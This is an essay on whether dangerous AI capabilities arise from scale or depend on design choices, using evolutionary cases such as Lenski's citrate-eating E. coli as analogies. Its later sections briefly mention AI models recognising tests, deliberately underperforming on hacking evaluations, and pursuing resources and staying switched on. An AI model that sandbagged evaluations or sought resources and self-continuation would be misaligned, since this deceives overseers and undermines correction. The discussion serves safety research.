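# Do dangerous AI capabilities come with scale, or do they depend on particular design choices?

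## What "convergent" and "contingent" mean, in evolution and in AI

In evolutionary biology, a convergent outcome is a feature, such as the eye, that evolves repeatedly from different starting points or along different paths. A contingent outcome is one that probably wouldn't have arisen if some earlier event, feature or choice had been different. Biologists have argued for decades over how much of life is convergent and how much is contingent, and people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed both the terms and the argument. They are concerned with a few abilities that could make an AI system dangerous, namely planning over long stretches of work, having an accurate picture of itself, recognising when it is being tested, and breaking into computers. If these abilities appear in any sufficiently large system, however it is built, then developers and regulators need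 to monitor the size of systems. If the abilities depend on a particular design, they can monitor the use of that design instead, and developers might be able to avoid it.

### Replaying life's tape

The modern form of the argument goes back to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. It is about the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in British Columbia that preserves sea animals from roughly half a billion years ago. Gould thought that many of these animals had body plans unlike anything alive now, and that most of those lines died out. One survivor was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of all vertebrates. Gould asked what would happen if one could rewind history to that moment and let it run again. If the survivors had lasted because they were better built, the same ones would survive every time. Gould thought the die-off was closer to a lottery,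 and pointed out that there are more than 17 trillion ways to draw ten survivors from a hundred designs. On that view, *Pikaia* might easily have died out, and vertebrates would never have evolved. Gould wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again."

Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist who did much of the work on those same fossils, came to the opposite view. He had speculated in 1985 that a rerun of the early Cambrian might have produced wiwaxiids, an extinct group, in place of molluscs, as the philosopher John Beatty notes in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006). But by 2003 he had concluded that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". On this view, physics and geometry leave only a few good solutions to a given problem, and lineages reach them through natural selection from many different starting points. Conway Morris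 (2010), in *Evolution*, calls the process "remarkably predictable" and gives many examples. Flight evolved at least twice among the theropods, the dinosaur group that includes birds, and the poisonous frogs of Madagascar closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that at least 49 animal lineages separately evolved organs that detect light, and that Australia's marsupials include 13 counterparts to placental mammals elsewhere, including a wolf, an anteater and a flying squirrel.

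Lists of convergent traits do not settle much, because one can just as easily list types that evolved only once. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) gives elephants, chameleons, octopuses and the platypus as examples. New Zealand had no native land mammals apart from bats, and moas, flightless parrots and giant snails filled the roles that mammals fill elsewhere. A bigger problem is that the lists have no denominator. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in different mammals, but nobody knows how many other lineages faced the same conditions and never grew them. Claims about AI have the same problem, because each demonstration that a large model has a skill adds to the count of successes, while large models that lack the skill attract less notice.

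### Two ways of depending on history

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "contingent," which has two senses that Beatty separates and Gould did not distinguish. The first is unpredictability, meaning that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Random mutations, and the order in which they occur, are enough to make two identical populations in identical environments evolve differently. The second is causal dependence, meaning that different starting points lead to different outcomes, even under the same pressures. Beatty contrasts this with a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim, so its final position shows no trace of where it started. Whales do show traces of their starting point. Like fish, they have good reason to lack legs, but they descend from four-legged animals and still have rudimentary pelvises. The two senses combine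 into one definition, in which the earlier state is necessary for the outcome but not sufficient.

Scholars still dispute whether Gould meant a replay from an identical starting point or from a slightly altered one, and *Wonderful Life* has passages describing each. Beatty, in the blog post *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, argues for the identical start, because the lottery metaphor only makes sense if chance acts after the replay begins. Blount and colleagues think Gould meant the altered start. The distinction matters because each version calls for a different experiment, and a feature can recur in one but not in the other. For example, it might appear in every rerun from one ancestor but in no rerun from another.

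### What trees are contingent on

That last pattern is common among living things, and trees are a good example. In 2023, alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, used trees to argue that convergence and contingency are not really opposites.

Earth has about three trillion trees, and their abundance reflects both the advantages of the tree form and the success of one ancestral lineage. Many kinds of plant evolved into trees separately, from ancestors that were not trees. But all of them are vascular plants, with internal tissue that carries water and sugars up and down the stem, and the consensus is that this tissue evolved only once, some 420 to 430 million years ago, in plants without leaves or roots. No trees have evolved outside that group. Similarly, sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved nearly the same body shape independently, but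 all of them started with a backbone. Squid and lobsters, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water but look very different.

A feature of this kind is conditionally convergent, meaning that it arises reliably once some precondition is in place, and rarely or never without it. Contingency is then a relation between two features, so it is more useful to ask what a feature is contingent on than whether it is contingent. Biologists had independently reached much the same position. Blount and colleagues write that evolution may be "deterministic within a clade but contingent at deeper phylogenetic levels", where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.

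The phrase "never without it" is the weakest part of the claim, because we can't observe a world in which vascular tissue failed to evolve. Plants competing for sunlight might have gained height in another way. *Prototaxites*, an organism long thought to be a giant fungus, grew as tall as eight metres at around the time the first vascular plants were spreading, and mosses could conceivably have gained height by living on something like it. But Earth had no tall plants for about 90% of the history of life, which suggests that competition for height itself begins only under particular conditions.

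The answer also depends on the definition of a tree, because broader definitions have older and more general preconditions. If a tree is any tall, woody, long-lived plant with a trunk, then tree ferns count and the precondition is vascular tissue. If the trunk must also thicken every year and lay down rings, tree ferns and coconut palms no longer count, and the precondition among living species is being a seed plant, a younger and smaller group. If a tree is anything tall that lives on light, the imaginary moss on its fungus counts too, and the precondition is only being a land plant.

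Some of the disagreement between Gould and Conway Morris seems to come from asking about different kinds of outcome. Gould asked about *Homo sapiens*, a very narrow target, while Conway Morris asks about broader categories, such as things that fly or swim fast. When one of twelve laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved a way to feed on citrate, Conway Morris accepted that this was due to chance but thought the finding "of only parochial relevance", since most other microbes can already use citrate.

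### Scale and design

To ask the same question about AI, we need terms for what a capability might depend on. A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large collection of adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training adjusts those numbers to improve the outputs.

Scale means the size of the model (how many adjustable numbers it has), the amount of data it learns from and the amount of computation used to train it. Engineers measure training compute as a total count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scale has attracted so much attention because of scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to past training runs, for predicting a model's average prediction error, or loss, from its size, data or compute. They have worked well over large ranges. But researchers can't tell from a lower loss alone which skills a model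 has gained, and two models with the same loss can differ in what they can do.

Architecture is how a network's parts fit together. Most leading language models are transformers, which relate all the words of a passage to one another through a mechanism called attention; older recurrent networks read the passage one step at a time. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, it learns further from worked examples, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for getting something right. Developers often build a scaffold around the finished model, ordinary software that gives it tools, a memory and the chance to try again. Every training run begins from a random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting values and the order in which it sees the data.

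Here, "design" means everything developers choose apart from scale: the architecture, the training method, the selection of data and the scaffold. Debates about "scale versus architecture" leave out most of these. A model that cannot navigate a computer network may need a different architecture, but it may equally need reinforcement learning, documents that somebody filtered out of its training data, or access to a command line. Scale and design are sometimes hard to separate. The quantity of data counts as scale and the choice of data as design, but a developer who doubles the data set usually changes both.

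The random seed is neither a matter of scale nor a design choice, so researchers can test the two senses of contingency separately. Training the same recipe again with a new seed tests for unpredictability, and changing the recipe while holding scale fixed tests for causal dependence.

### From trees to AI capabilities

The practical advice from the 2023 argument about trees is to find what a dangerous capability is contingent on and intervene there, before that precondition has spread. Much work on AI safety instead assumes that developers will test for a dangerous feature and discard or retrain the systems that show it. Preventing trees that way would mean patrolling the landscape and cutting down anything woody above a certain height, and it would fail if a single fast-growing plant escaped notice. Stopping vascular tissue from getting established would have been far more reliable.

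The worked example was situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in real use and to reason about itself. The proposed precondition was learning from data produced by the system's own actions. If this guess is right, a system without that feedback loop would not readily become aware of its situation. As with trees, the conclusion depends heavily on the definition. A broad definition requires only that the model behave differently in training and in use, while a narrow one requires an accurate self-model that holds up in unfamiliar settings. The recommendation was to use the narrowest definition that still covers the catastrophic cases, because it will have the most specific precondition and so provide the most opportunities to intervene.

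This was a conjecture offered without an experiment, but it does make a testable prediction. Pretraining on text that people wrote supplies no such loop, while post-training with rewards does, because the model learns from how its own answers scored. Situational awareness should therefore be weak after pretraining and grow during post-training. The policy advice looks harder to follow. Developers of leading models use reward-based post-training because it makes the models more useful, and pretraining now has a slower loop of its own, since the web pages it uses include a good deal of text by earlier models. Plants, similarly, could not easily have done without vascular tissue. A precondition is a good place to intervene only if it has not already spread and if giving it up would do less harm than the danger it would prevent.

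The tree argument was partly a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who had used the two words in the ordinary way, as opposites. He calls ruin contingent if changing one detail would prevent it, as in a story where superintelligent AI is easy to control but the wrong organisation happens to build it first. Convergent ruin is disaster that almost all paths lead to, so fixing any single detail would not prevent it. "Convergent doom isn't the same as inevitable doom", he writes. If the only way out were an international shutdown of all training runs larger than GPT-4 for six years, he would still call the doom convergent, since that is far more than humanity usually manages. His question is about the fate of the world, which also depends on politics and competition between companies. Whether a capability such as hacking is convergent is a narrower question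 that experiments can address, and the answer doesn't settle whether the world is safe.

Jan Kulveit, a researcher with the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, gives a more general account of how convergence carries over to AI, based on a pressure, an attractor state that the pressure pushes things towards, and a basin of starting points from which they reach it. For sharks and dolphins, the pressure is the energy needed to move through water and the attractor is the torpedo shape. The basin is Beatty's bowl, and an animal without a backbone starts outside its rim. Kulveit also suggests inferring pressures from their results. Alien scientists with only models of animal shapes and some family history could work out a fair amount about water, and people trying to foresee advanced AI might likewise infer the pressures on it from what evolution arrived at repeatedly. Kulveit concedes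 that it is hard to find where the rim lies. A case of convergence in animals does not show that AI systems start inside it.

Kulveit's *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies this picture to concepts. Describing an apple atom by atom would take something like 10^25 numbers, whereas describing it as one object takes only a handful, such as its position and momentum. Any system with limited memory benefits from the shorter description, so brains and image-recognition networks both end up with something like the concept of an apple. But the match can be shallow, since changes that a person barely notices in a photograph of an apple can make a standard network classify it as a toaster. Kulveit cites an experiment in which Fort and colleagues trained networks on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to agree. The networks became much harder to fool, and the alterations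 that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, when an image of a cloud was altered to look like a mountain to the network, the cloud gained a dark outline and its white became snow. Kulveit concludes that human-like visual concepts are convergent, given pictures from the internet, but contingent on the network having some built-in indifference to resolution.

Kulveit classifies this under architecture, but it could equally go under inputs and training method, which is a reason to define "design" broadly. It also comes from a single line of work on image recognition, which is quite different from planning or hacking. A commenter on the post argued more generally that if the only pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little memory and time, then nearly every learner shares them, and convergence should be more robust than Kulveit expects. The main question is how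 far these shared pressures extend, and the answer may well differ between capabilities.

### Capabilities, goals and tendencies

Convergence of capabilities is different from instrumental convergence, a term from the literature on AI risk. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar subgoals, because money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost anything. It concerns what a system would try to do once it has goals and the competence to pursue them. Convergence of capabilities concerns how systems come to have that competence. Either claim could be true without the other. For instance, long-range planning might need a special training method, and every system that had it might still seek resources.

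A capability also differs from the tendency to use it. A model may be able to write a working attack on a web server but decline to, or be able to recognise a test but behave no differently during one. Post-training often changes the tendency and leaves the ability largely unchanged. A low score on a hacking test can therefore mean that the model lacks the skill, is refusing, or is deliberately underperforming. If the score falls when researchers remove a suspected precondition, they still have to find out which of these changed.

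### Three tests

The biological debate suggests three questions to ask about any dangerous capability. The first is whether it recurs in replays. In AI, a replay means training the same model again from a new random seed, or restarting from a copy saved partway through training. This is the cleanest of the three tests, but it bears only on the first sense of contingency, because a skill that appears under every seed may still depend entirely on something all the runs had in common.

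One test of convergence is whether a trait arises in independent lineages. For AI, that means models with different architectures, data and developers. Few models are that independent. All elephants have trunks because they inherited them from one ancestor, which isn't convergence. Similarly, most leading language models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of web text by people who read one another's papers. A trait they share is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than the number of companies would suggest.

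Rarity can also mislead, because an innovation that is easy to evolve may appear only once or twice if the first lineages to have it keep later ones out. In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) ask why the ability to live on light has evolved only twice in more than three billion years. In their model, one existing system does better in dim light and the other in bright light, so together they fill the available niches. A new system would work poorly at first and lose to whichever was already there. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* raises the same possibility for human intelligence, which may have begun in several lineages before our own "pulled up the ladder". Similarly, an AI design might have no serious rivals because it came first.

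Researchers can test whether a capability depends on a suspected precondition by removing that precondition and keeping everything else the same. For example, they can leave a kind of document out of the training data, skip a stage of post-training, or take away the scaffold. Biologists can seldom do this to whole lineages. If the capability survives, it did not need what was removed. If it disappears, the result holds only for the scales tested, because a larger model might reach the same capability by another route, just as plants without vascular tissue might have evolved another way to grow tall.

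## How biologists test for contingency: replayed bacteria and key innovations

Biologists can rerun a few thousand generations of bacterial evolution, though they can't rerun the Cambrian. Bacteria divide several times a day and survive freezing, so a laboratory can save a population at many points in its history and later restart it from any of them.

### Twelve flasks of *E. coli*

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lenski began the longest experiment of this kind in 1988, with twelve populations of *E. coli* grown from a single clone. Every day the laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it multiplies a hundredfold. Every 500 generations, or about 75 days, it freezes a sample of each population. Nothing enters the flasks from outside, the conditions never change and the bacteria cannot swap genes. Any difference between populations must therefore come from random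 mutation, or from luck in which cells get transferred. *Replaying Evolution* (Blount, 2017) describes the design as running evolution twelve times at once.

The twelve populations mostly evolved alike. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that all of them came to grow faster on glucose, the sugar in the broth, and lost the ability to live on another sugar, ribose. At least three genes mutated in every population, even though most genes mutated in none. This is weaker support for Conway Morris than it looks, because the broth was designed to offer one main way of getting food, and all twelve populations started from an ancestor already suited to it.

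The broth also contained a second possible food, citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron and was about twelve times as concentrated as the glucose. *E. coli* cannot eat citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use that inability to help identify the species. The cells can digest citrate once it is inside them, and they have a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings it in, but the gene is turned off when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, no population evolved the ability to eat citrate in the presence of oxygen. By then each population had gone through billions of mutations in a genome of about 4.6 million DNA letters, so every possible single-letter change had probably occurred many times in each.

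In January 2003 Tim Cooper, a researcher in the laboratory, noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the rest. Every earlier case had turned out to be contamination, so the laboratory threw the population away and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again, and tests showed that the cells were *E. coli* from the original line and were eating citrate. The earliest frozen sample found to contain citrate users came from generation 31,500, when they made up about 0.5% of the population. They rose to 19%, then fell to about 1% by generation 33,000, and may have come close to dying out before they took over. Blount and colleagues think they fell because relatives that could not use citrate had become better at competing for glucose.

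### Replaying from the freezer

There were two plausible explanations for why this happened so late and only once. The trait might need one extremely rare mutation, such as a particular rearrangement of the chromosome, which could have happened at any time. Or it might need an ordinary mutation that works only in cells that already carry certain others. Replays could help distinguish between these explanations. Cells from any point in the population's history should be equally likely to produce the mutation if it is just rare, but later cells should produce it more often if it depends on earlier mutations.

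Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published the test in 2008. They revived clones from the ancestor and from many later points, and ran three sets of replays. In the first, they grew 72 new populations under the usual daily routine, and 4 evolved to use citrate. In the other two, they spread cells on plates where citrate was the only food. 5 of 340 replays succeeded in the second set, and 8 of 2,800 in the third. Every success came from a clone frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The researchers also screened 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor and another 9 trillion from clones of the first 15,000 generations, and found no citrate users.

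That is good evidence for contingency under the conditions of the experiment. It also shows how weak a precondition's effect can be. By generation 20,000, something had raised the chance of the trait from too low to measure to very low, so even the late clones nearly always failed to evolve it. In Beatty's terms, the earlier state was necessary but far from sufficient.

Lenski's group divides the history of the trait into three stages:

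- Potentiation is the build-up of mutations that make the trait possible, or more likely, without producing it.
- Actualisation is the mutation that first produces the trait. Here, part of the chromosome was copied in such a way that a second *citT* gene landed beside a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.
- Refinement is everything that then improves the trait. The cells gained extra copies of the new arrangement, and a mutation in another gene, *dctA*, let them recover a useful molecule that they give up in exchange for citrate.

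Potentiation was the hardest stage to explain. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, traced part of it to the gene *gltA*. An early mutation in this gene helped cells grow on acetate, and later helped the first, weak citrate users survive. Once citrate use had improved, the mutation became a handicap, and further mutations in the gene more than cancelled its effect. So a precondition may spread for reasons unrelated to the trait it later makes possible, and tests for that trait may not detect it. A test for citrate use at generation 20,000 would have found nothing, although the trait had already become more likely to evolve. Developers who test AI models only for a fully developed dangerous skill could also miss a precondition.

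### The 2016 challenge

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, attributed the long wait to Lenski's daily transfers, which gave cells that could not use citrate a fresh supply of glucose. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as the only food, or with just enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations. In the second case, they transferred the cells once a week. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. The four they sequenced had the same kinds of mutation as Lenski's strain. They concluded that the rarity of Lenski's mutant was "an artifact of the experimental conditions and not a unique evolutionary event".

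Counting in generations somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because starving cultures can sit for weeks with little growth. The mutants took between 19 and 134 days to appear. But six of them came from Lenski's starting strain, each after 63 days, and one of the six arose in broth with the same low levels of glucose and citrate as his. These results are hard to reconcile with any claim that *E. coli* needs 20,000 generations of preparation. In *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, Roth and Maisnier-Patin proposed that the delay in Lenski's experiment came from intermittent selection, and that the idea of historical contingency might need to be reinterpreted. Blount's own observations make this explanation plausible. The earliest citrate users hardly grew for many hours after the glucose ran out, so daily transfers left them little time to benefit from the citrate, while weekly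 transfers give them much longer.

Blount and Lenski replied on Lenski's blog, disputing both the speed and the criticism of contingency. Their claim concerned the long-term experiment, where later clones evolved the trait more readily than earlier ones, and success under another routine does not undo that result. Van Hofwegen and colleagues also used no clones from the later generations of Lenski's population, so they did not test whether potentiation would have helped under their conditions. The trait's rarity also supports Lenski. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that after 30 years it had evolved in only one of the twelve flasks. Their explanation is that a population had to keep its potential to use citrate until competition among its members had eased.

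Both sides' data are compatible if a trait can be contingent on a precondition under some conditions but not others. When the bacteria were transferred daily and so regularly received new glucose, citrate use depended on earlier mutations. When citrate was the only food left for long periods, citrate use evolved repeatedly. The *citT* gene was a precondition throughout, as Van Hofwegen and colleagues never obtained a citrate user from a strain in which it had been deleted. Citrate use is therefore conditionally convergent, meaning that it evolves repeatedly when the bacteria have *citT* and selection is strong enough.

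### Giving populations different pasts

Besides replaying one history from frozen samples, biologists can give populations different histories and then put them all in the same new environment. Batarseh, Batarseh and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress*, began with bacteria that had spent 2,000 generations at 42.2 °C. Most had adapted through a mutation in either *rho* or *rpoB*, and rarely in both genes. The researchers picked five clones of each type, made six copies of each, and kept them at 19 °C for 1,000 generations. Populations with the *rho* history ended up 6.4% fitter than the original ancestor on average, and those with the *rpoB* history only 1.0% fitter. Controls that had never lived in the heat gained 3.4%, so the *rho* history had helped the bacteria adapt to the cold and the *rpoB* history had hindered them. The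 two groups also adapted to the cold through mutations in different sets of genes.

Whether evolution appears contingent can depend on what researchers measure. In *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013) took 60 lineages of a plant virus that had adapted to various hosts and passed them all through tobacco plants 15 times. Afterwards, their earlier hosts had little effect on their ability to infect plants and cause disease, but 68 of the 94 earlier mutations were still present in their genomes. Two AI models with equal scores on a hacking test could likewise differ internally, and a safety method that relied on the internal workings of one might fail on the other.

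Convergence and contingency can occur in the same genes, and *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both in starving bacteria. It defines a contingent mutation as one whose benefit depends on an earlier mutation, and such a mutation may be quite likely once the earlier one has occurred. Trees and vascular tissue show the same pattern, but in bacteria biologists can watch it happen.

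### Key innovations and the columbine's spurs

Most of the history of life left no frozen samples, so biologists have to compare living groups instead. They have put particular effort into studying key innovations. A key innovation is now generally defined as a new trait causally linked to a higher diversification rate, which is the rate at which a group gains species by splitting minus the rate at which it loses them to extinction.

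The usual test compares sister groups, two groups that descend from the same split in the family tree. They are the same age by definition, so if one has many more species than the other, it must have diversified faster. If the larger group has the trait and the smaller one lacks it, the trait is a candidate explanation.

Columbines, the genus *Aquilegia*, are a standard example. Their petals extend backwards into long hollow spurs with nectar at the far end, so only an animal with a long enough tongue or beak can reach it. Hodges and Arnold proposed in 1995 that the spurs were a key innovation. If a population's spurs change to suit a new pollinator, that animal may stop visiting the old population. The two populations then no longer interbreed and can become separate species. *Aquilegia* has more than 50 species, while its close relative *Semiaquilegia*, which lacks long spurs, has only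 one or a few.

To judge how surprising such a difference is, suppose that neither group has an advantage and every species is equally likely to be the next to split. Then every way of dividing a given number of species between the two groups is equally probable. For 51 species there are 50 possible divisions, from 1 and 50 to 50 and 1, so the chance that the spurred group would have 50 of them is 1 in 50. If the spurless group had five species instead of one, the chance that the spurred group would have 50 or more of the 55 would be 5 in 54, or about 9%, which is not very surprising.

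Even the 2% figure is too generous, because biologists chose to study columbines partly for their many species, and a group picked for its size will naturally look unusually large. The two groups also differ in much besides spurs, such as where they live, so a single comparison cannot show which difference was responsible. The remedy is to find other plants in which spurs evolved separately and compare each group with its sister group. If spurs made no difference, the spurred group would be larger in about half of these pairs, and the chance of it being larger in every one of five pairs would be 1 in 32. Other differences should tend to cancel out, because it is unlikely that every spurred group also happened to live on mountains. Hodges and Arnold did look at other spurred plants, and these too tended to have more species than their sister groups. Canals that carry latex or resin, which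 defend plants against insects, allow an even better test because they evolved about 40 times.

Vascular tissue and human language each evolved only once, so biologists have no second pair to examine. This is the main objection to calling them key innovations, though the label sounds reasonable. Critics also point out that a single label can hide a long series of changes. The biologist Ernst Mayr named bird flight as a key innovation in 1963, but flight required changes to the brain, the breastbone and much else that arose millions of years apart. In AI, "key innovation" naturally describes a design change that opened the way to many others, and the transformer is the obvious candidate. It raises the same difficulties, since it was invented once and came into use while computing power and data sets were also growing quickly.

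### What "evolved once" can show

The fact that a trait evolved only once is, on its own, poor evidence that it was a fluke. If each of twelve isolated populations had the same chance of evolving citrate use in the time available, one success in twelve would be statistically compatible with a chance of anywhere between about 0.2% and 38%. The difference between early and late replays persuaded Blount and colleagues instead.

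Outside the laboratory, a trait might appear unique for several other reasons. One, already raised for photosynthesis and human intelligence, is that the first lineage to evolve the trait may prevent others from evolving it. Lenski's experiment rules this out between flasks, because the citrate users in one flask could not affect the other eleven, where citrate remained available every day.

Another reason is that lineages disappear. In a 2006 paper, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 supposedly unique innovations with 55 that evolved more than once, and found that the first group was significantly older. Early evolution may have been less repeatable, but the same pattern would appear if old innovations had often evolved several times and all but one of the lineages had since died out and left no recognisable fossils. This could easily have happened in the citrate experiment.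 If the first users had dwindled from 1% to nothing, their broth would never have turned cloudy. Weak citrate users may have come and gone unnoticed in the other flasks.

Lineages sometimes fail to converge for a reason that nobody has measured. Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, studied ten lineages of fish that had independently moved into springs full of hydrogen sulfide, a poison that blocks respiration. Some pairs of lineages had changed the activity of many of the same genes, while other pairs shared far fewer changes. Close relatives were no more alike in this than distant ones. Lineages were more alike when their springs were closer in temperature, acidity, climate and other conditions. Differences between the springs other than the sulfide they shared therefore explain part of the variation that might have looked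 like chance.

The hidden difference can also be a past event. A few lakes in western Canada each contain two distinct forms of stickleback, one feeding on the bottom and the other in open water, while similar lakes nearby have only one form. Blount recounts that the biologist J. D. McPhail traced this difference to the sea, which had flooded the two-form lakes a second time and brought in a second wave of colonists. The split into two forms was repeatable in lakes that had been colonized twice.

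Outcomes may repeat because a shared past has ruled out the alternatives, rather than because they are the best ones available. Blount describes a study of digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Those with no evolutionary past reached many different end states in the same simple environment, but the number of end states fell as the organisms accumulated history.

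### The evolution of intelligence, seen by its products

Human intelligence is the case that matters most to AI forecasters, and it is the hardest to interpret. A common argument is that since unguided natural selection produced human minds, engineers who understand what they are doing should be able to produce something comparable before long. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. Observers will find that it evolved on their planet whether it evolves on almost every suitable planet or on one in a trillion trillion. So its evolution here does not by itself show that it was easy.

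They looked for evidence that avoids this problem, and the best comes from animals that are not our ancestors. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so the selection effect does not guarantee that we would find any. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago, and complex learning and problem-solving evolved separately in the two lines. This suggests that much of the evolution from simple nervous systems to flexible behaviour is repeatable. It is not evidence about the steps before that ancestor, because both lines inherited them, or about the steps from clever animals to language and science, which only one living lineage has completed.

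How much weight to give our own existence as evidence depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from the fact that one is an observer. On one view, we should favour theories on which more observers exist, which strongly supports the idea that intelligence evolves easily. On another, we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, however many there are, and the selection effect then keeps much of its force. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the other evidence either removes the objection completely or weakens it only moderately, depending on which view is right. The optimistic argument is therefore weakened but not refuted. It is about whether engineers could reproduce what evolution did, and it offers little help in judging whether simply making a neural network larger would be enough.

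### Where the analogy with AI breaks

Some alignment researchers think forecasters should stop drawing lessons from evolution. They mainly object to the "sharp left turn", the prediction that an AI system's abilities will suddenly leap ahead in many fields at once while the methods for controlling it fail to keep up. People who expect this often point to humans, who went from stone tools to spacecraft with hardly any genetic change.

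According to one detailed reply, the human leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only the slow change in genes carries over. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, against a single round of genetic selection. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it builds up knowledge roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, the leap came when culture ended this waste. AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate, because developers put most of their computing power directly into training one large model. The reply accepts that AI progress could still become very fast, for instance if AI systems take over AI research, but that would be a different mechanism and should be judged on its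 own evidence.

This objection is sound against borrowing an outcome from evolution without its cause, but weaker against borrowing a method. Researchers can learn from rerunning a process from a saved point, or from removing a suspected precondition, whether they are studying bacteria or AI training runs. For any particular lesson from biology, it is reasonable to check whether the mechanism behind it has a counterpart in AI.

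The lesson of the citrate dispute passes that check fairly well. The trait took 31,500 generations to appear as a by-product but only weeks when survival depended on it. Likewise, a skill that is weak or missing in a model trained only to predict text may develop quickly once developers reward the model for using it. So if a capability has not emerged by accident, that is poor evidence that it would be hard to obtain on purpose.

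Engineers can also skip steps that evolution has to take. A lineage cannot pass through a form that fails to survive. Developers can keep a method that works badly today because they expect it to work well with more data, and they can make several changes at once. Similarly, in 1998 Pos and colleagues genetically engineered an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli* to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen by adding many copies of *citT*, permanently switched on. The bacteria did not need the long evolutionary history because the researchers knew which gene to change. Contingency that comes from taking small, blind steps should therefore be weaker in AI than in biology, at least for capabilities that developers want and can measure.

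The most serious difference is that AI models are not developed independently. Lenski's twelve populations count as twelve trials only because nothing passes between the flasks. In the wild, bacteria can acquire DNA from other species. Microbiologists have found *E. coli* from farm animals and hospital patients that live on citrate in the presence of oxygen, thanks to small loops of DNA that they presumably picked up this way. AI development is much closer to this than to Lenski's experiment. Companies share papers and web text, hire one another's staff, and sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones. A capability that depended on a single rare invention could spread to every leading model soon after the invention was published, and anyone who counted the models would mistake it for a convergent one.

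## Does architecture matter? Recurrent networks, transformers and their rivals

The transformer, introduced in 2017, may have made later AI progress possible, or it may have been one of several designs that would have led to much the same abilities. Researchers can test this indirectly by training recurrent networks, transformers and newer rivals with the same amount of compute and comparing the results.

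### How each design uses earlier text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, a model has to draw on the ones before it. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of them, a list of numbers of fixed length that it updates after each token. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, has gates that control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new token to add. Because the summary can't grow, recurrent networks lose details as the text gets longer. They are also slow to train, because they can't process a token until they have finished the one before it.

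A transformer keeps a separate record of every earlier token. For each new token it computes a "query", compares this with a "key" stored for each earlier token, and draws most heavily on the tokens that match best. It can therefore recover an exact name from thousands of words back. During training it can also process all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits modern chips. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, and the records take up memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that a standard attention layer in a mid-sized model stores 512 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, compared with about one megabyte for a modern recurrent layer.

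### What the transformer was worth

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. It fits a scaling law, in which methods improve steadily each year, to test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a gain in compute efficiency of about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

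In their preferred model, Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But their models without that assumption fitted the data almost as well, so we can't tell from the historical record whether the gains depended on scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure the effect. Using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), they swapped individual parts for alternatives and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes had made little difference:

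| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 5% |
| Newer activation function, the formula that each unit applies | 1.17-fold |
| Newer way of encoding word order | 1.44-fold |
| Newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67-fold |
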